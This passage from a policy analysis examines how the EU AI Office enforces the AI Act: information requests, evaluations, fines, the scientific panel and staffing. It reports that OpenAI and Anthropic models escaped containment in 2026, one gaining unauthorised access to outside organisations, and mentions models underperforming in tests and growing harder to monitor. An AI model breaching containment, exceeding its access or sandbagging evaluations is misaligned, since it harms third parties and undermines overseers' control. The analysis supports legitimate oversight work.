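The European Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Office's activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, A could study the Office's questions and train its next model to answer them correctly. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection. Giving the model 20 attempts at each of 200 tasks would require 4,000 runs, which would take almost 17 days at 10 runs an hour but only 40 hours at 100 an hour.

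Even so, the Office's testers face the same measurement problems as other evaluators. A model may underperform in their tests, and testing a current model gives only weak evidence of how its developer behaved in the past.

Before using either power, the Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes in WSGR Data Advisor that the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if those talks don't settle its concerns.

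### Orders and fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

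The first item omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties, so the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can make a company add safeguards. Withdrawal, the harshest measure, has no such condition in the text, although a court would expect a strong justification for it. A company can also offer safeguards during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

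In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and finds on an initial examination that the provider has broken the law. These measures can include a ban on offering the model.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company intentionally or negligently broke the rules for providers, failed to answer a request properly, ignored a required measure, or refused access for an evaluation. The Commission must consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount. The company gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings,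 and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

How well fines deter cheating depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion would earn an extra €300 million by launching early without proper tests. The maximum fine is €600 million. If the company puts its chance of being caught and fined the maximum at 30 percent, its expected fine is €180 million, so it gains by cheating. It breaks even at 50 percent. Damage to its reputation and the threat of a market ban would also discourage cheating, but the Office still needs good ways of detecting it.

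### The first requests and the new reporting channels

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Some accounts give 29 August, but that was a Saturday. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Providers would be unwise to rely on that precedent, because Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for not complying with a request.

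Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said these covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

Requests only reach problems that somebody suspects, and other people may notice different ones. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists three channels through which they can contact the Office:

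- **Citizens and businesses** can complain about a provider. They see only what the product does, but there are very many of them.
- **Downstream companies**, which build on another developer's model, can report concerns about it. They may be the first to discover that its documentation is wrong.
- **Whistleblowers** who work with a provider can report what happens inside it. One of A's engineers could tell the Office about the three missing runs even if A had deleted the records.

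A whistleblower's report is likely to be the most revealing of the three and also the riskiest to make. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it does so through the national laws of the member states, which may give little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose employer retaliates. Because there are few possible sources, a detailed report could also reveal who wrote it. The Office still has to check what it hears, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge.

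### The scientific panel

The European Commission announced the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The panel has 60 experts, mostly from academia, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission allowed at most three nationals of any country. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. It must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but the alert gives the Office a clear basis for testing the model. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* sets the threshold at a simple majority of all members,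 which means 31 votes if every seat is filled. That protects companies from alerts backed by only a few alarmed experts, but it may be slow in an emergency. No alert appears in the Commission's accounts of the October and November meetings. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped human control, models whose behaviour is getting harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself. It met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions, and they discussed the panel's priorities for evaluations and for each main area of risk, according to the European Commission.

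Independence is a difficulty here too. The panel's rules require members to be independent of AI providers, and the European Commission pays them for the tasks the Office gives them. But the members include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The Office lacks experience like his, and without such people the panel would know much less about how the laboratories work. Members publish declarations of interest. It would also be sensible for them to stay out of decisions about companies they have recently worked with.

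### The containment incidents of summer 2026

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's breached Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies have signed the Code, and both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October.

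The Office asked the companies about every instance of a model breaching containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. By late November it had asked for more details, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Without the word "every", a company could discuss only the incidents it had already made public. The question about the EU matters because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and a company may argue that a break-in at a few foreign organisations posed no such risk.

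The incidents also show how much each check could have helped beforehand. OpenAI had underestimated what its model could do, so an honest Model Report would probably have contained the same mistake. External evaluators usually test a model and not the developer's isolation measures, so they would probably have missed the weakness in OpenAI's. The Office might have found it through a request for information, if someone there had asked how OpenAI contained models with reduced safeguards. It could have tested the containment directly through an evaluation with access to the infrastructure. But the Office could not use either power until 2 August, after OpenAI's breach.

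### Does the Act cover tests inside a laboratory?

The legal dispute begins with Article 2(8) of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Under it, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy justifies this exclusion as a way to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and extends it to research aimed at a product. On this reading, the Commission cannot punish a company for an accident while testing an unreleased model, but other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, would still apply.

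The exception in Article 2(8) for "testing in real world conditions" may not cover an agent's break-in at a real company. The Act uses the phrase for planned tests of a system outside the laboratory, and neither developer planned the break-ins.

The opposite reading relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). Development mostly happens before release, so the word "development" would have almost no effect if Article 2(8) excluded everything before then.

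The Commission's guidance supports this second reading. According to its *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be long before release. If the company contests the classification and loses, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold during training. The Code likewise calls for signatories to assess risks over the model's whole life. However, neither document can widen the Act, and only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

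The two articles can be reconciled. A company may research and test freely, but once it sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to show that it dealt properly with the risks of developing that model. An escape during testing would then be evidence of poor risk assessment, but not an offence in itself. This is close to the Commission's reported thinking. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

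But under this solution, a model nobody sells might escape the Act altogether. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) suggests instead that the exemption for testing arguably ends when a company starts using the model internally, unless it developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. He points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that companies increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. Pistillo, who works for Apollo Research, treats the question as open.

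Article 2(8) covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so the result may differ from one model to another. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU at the time of the test, Article 2(8) doesn't cover that test. The company's case is much stronger for an unreleased model.

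Timing is another problem for the Commission. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the power to fine did not, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. The Commission's promise to assume that signatories were acting in good faith also covered the period up to 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses persisted after that date, or that a company gave misleading answers to its requests.

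On balance, the Commission's reading is better for models that reached the EU market, because it gives both articles an effect. For models that stayed inside the laboratory, the exemption is hard to overcome without Pistillo's argument, which no court has tested.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly in December or January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) shows that the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, so it is under little legal pressure to act quickly.

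### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Stan said in late July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 staff in the whole Office. Politis counts 71 in the two units together. These figures roughly agree, and the small differences may reflect when each person counted. The Commission wants about 40 more people in 2027. Soares puts the proposal at 38 extra posts and notes that it depends on the EU budget.

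By a rough calculation, the 38-person safety team could test one new model a year from each of ten providers, although it would have fewer people for reading reports and following up incidents. Suppose each model needs four tests, one for each of the Code's specified risks, and each test occupies three people for 20 business days. The tests would take 2,400 working days, or about 11 people for a year. With three models per provider, they would need about 33 people, leaving only about five for everything else.

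Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible for expensive tests, but the Office could still send every provider the same written questions, which cost much less.

The AI Office can also buy help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including work on evaluations for the four specified risks. For formal evaluations, it can appoint panel members directly, choose experts from a standing list or use ordinary public procurement. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support, and Agence Europe reports that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Contractors add skilled people quickly, but the Office needs enough expertise of its own to notice when a contractor's test is poor, or it will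 rely on the contractor instead of the developer.

Hungary has proposed putting EU teams inside the laboratories. The American nuclear regulator similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. These inspectors see everyday practice that no written answer would describe, such as staff routinely skipping a safety check. The regulator limits their stay at one site, normally to seven years, to keep them from growing too close to the plant's staff.

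Resident teams would suit containment checks, because isolation measures can change from week to week. But placing two people at each of ten providers would take more than half of the current safety team, and most of them would have to live in the United States. The legal basis is also doubtful. The Commission can demand access as extensive as an employee's, but only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose. A permanent presence would need the companies' consent or a new law.

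### Adviser and enforcer

Before August 2026, the AI Office mostly helped companies understand their duties, and Mätzler found its supervision "very cooperative". A Commission official told Soares that the Office wants to keep up a "constructive dialogue". Cooperation benefits both sides while a company is trying to comply, but it becomes harder when the company has something to admit.

Suppose one of developer A's agents nearly leaves its test environment, and A doesn't have to report it. If A tells the Office, it may get useful advice, and other developers may get a warning. But A may also get a formal request and then an investigation, so a lawyer would probably advise A to say nothing.

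The procedural rules add to A's worries. In formal proceedings, the accused company can see the European Commission's file, and anyone who volunteers a document for those proceedings agrees that the company may see it. Information that A volunteered about a shared weakness could therefore reach people working for a competitor. The Commission shows unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must keep them confidential, and it can withhold the most sensitive documents. These limits should prevent most leaks, but a cautious company may still wait for a formal request before sharing information.

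Companies also have good reasons to share information with the Office. It can demand the same information later, and a company will look worse if it has hidden something. A company that offers adequate safeguards early may end the matter without a fine. The threat of enforcement therefore probably makes companies more open about problems the Office is likely to discover and less open about others. Most near misses are unlikely to be discovered, which strengthens the case for having a separate body receive reports, as NASA does in aviation.

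The opposite danger is that the Office is too lenient. It organised the drafting of the Code, and the Commission then declared the Code adequate. If a company followed the Code and its model still caused a disaster, the Commission could find a breach of Article 55 only by accepting that the method it had approved was not good enough. It would be much more comfortable concluding that the company had departed from the Code, or that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Two members of the scientific panel, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, also chaired groups that drafted the Code. They know better than almost anyone what it was meant to achieve, but they may not be the best people to judge whether it failed, because they helped write it.

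Political pressure could have the same effect. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, pushed in the other direction, complaining that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted, Uuk reports.

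The Office has made requests for four months without opening formal proceedings, and it is hard to tell at this stage whether this reflects caution or reluctance. It has reasons to be cautious. Its powers are new, the legal question is untested, its two opponents are well funded, and losing a case in court could weaken the Act for years. The Commission has to issue a decision when it closes formal proceedings, but not when it chooses never to open them. It could publish a short explanation, leaving out trade secrets, whenever it looks into a serious incident and takes no further action. Companies would then learn what the Office considers acceptable, and critics could respond to its reasons.
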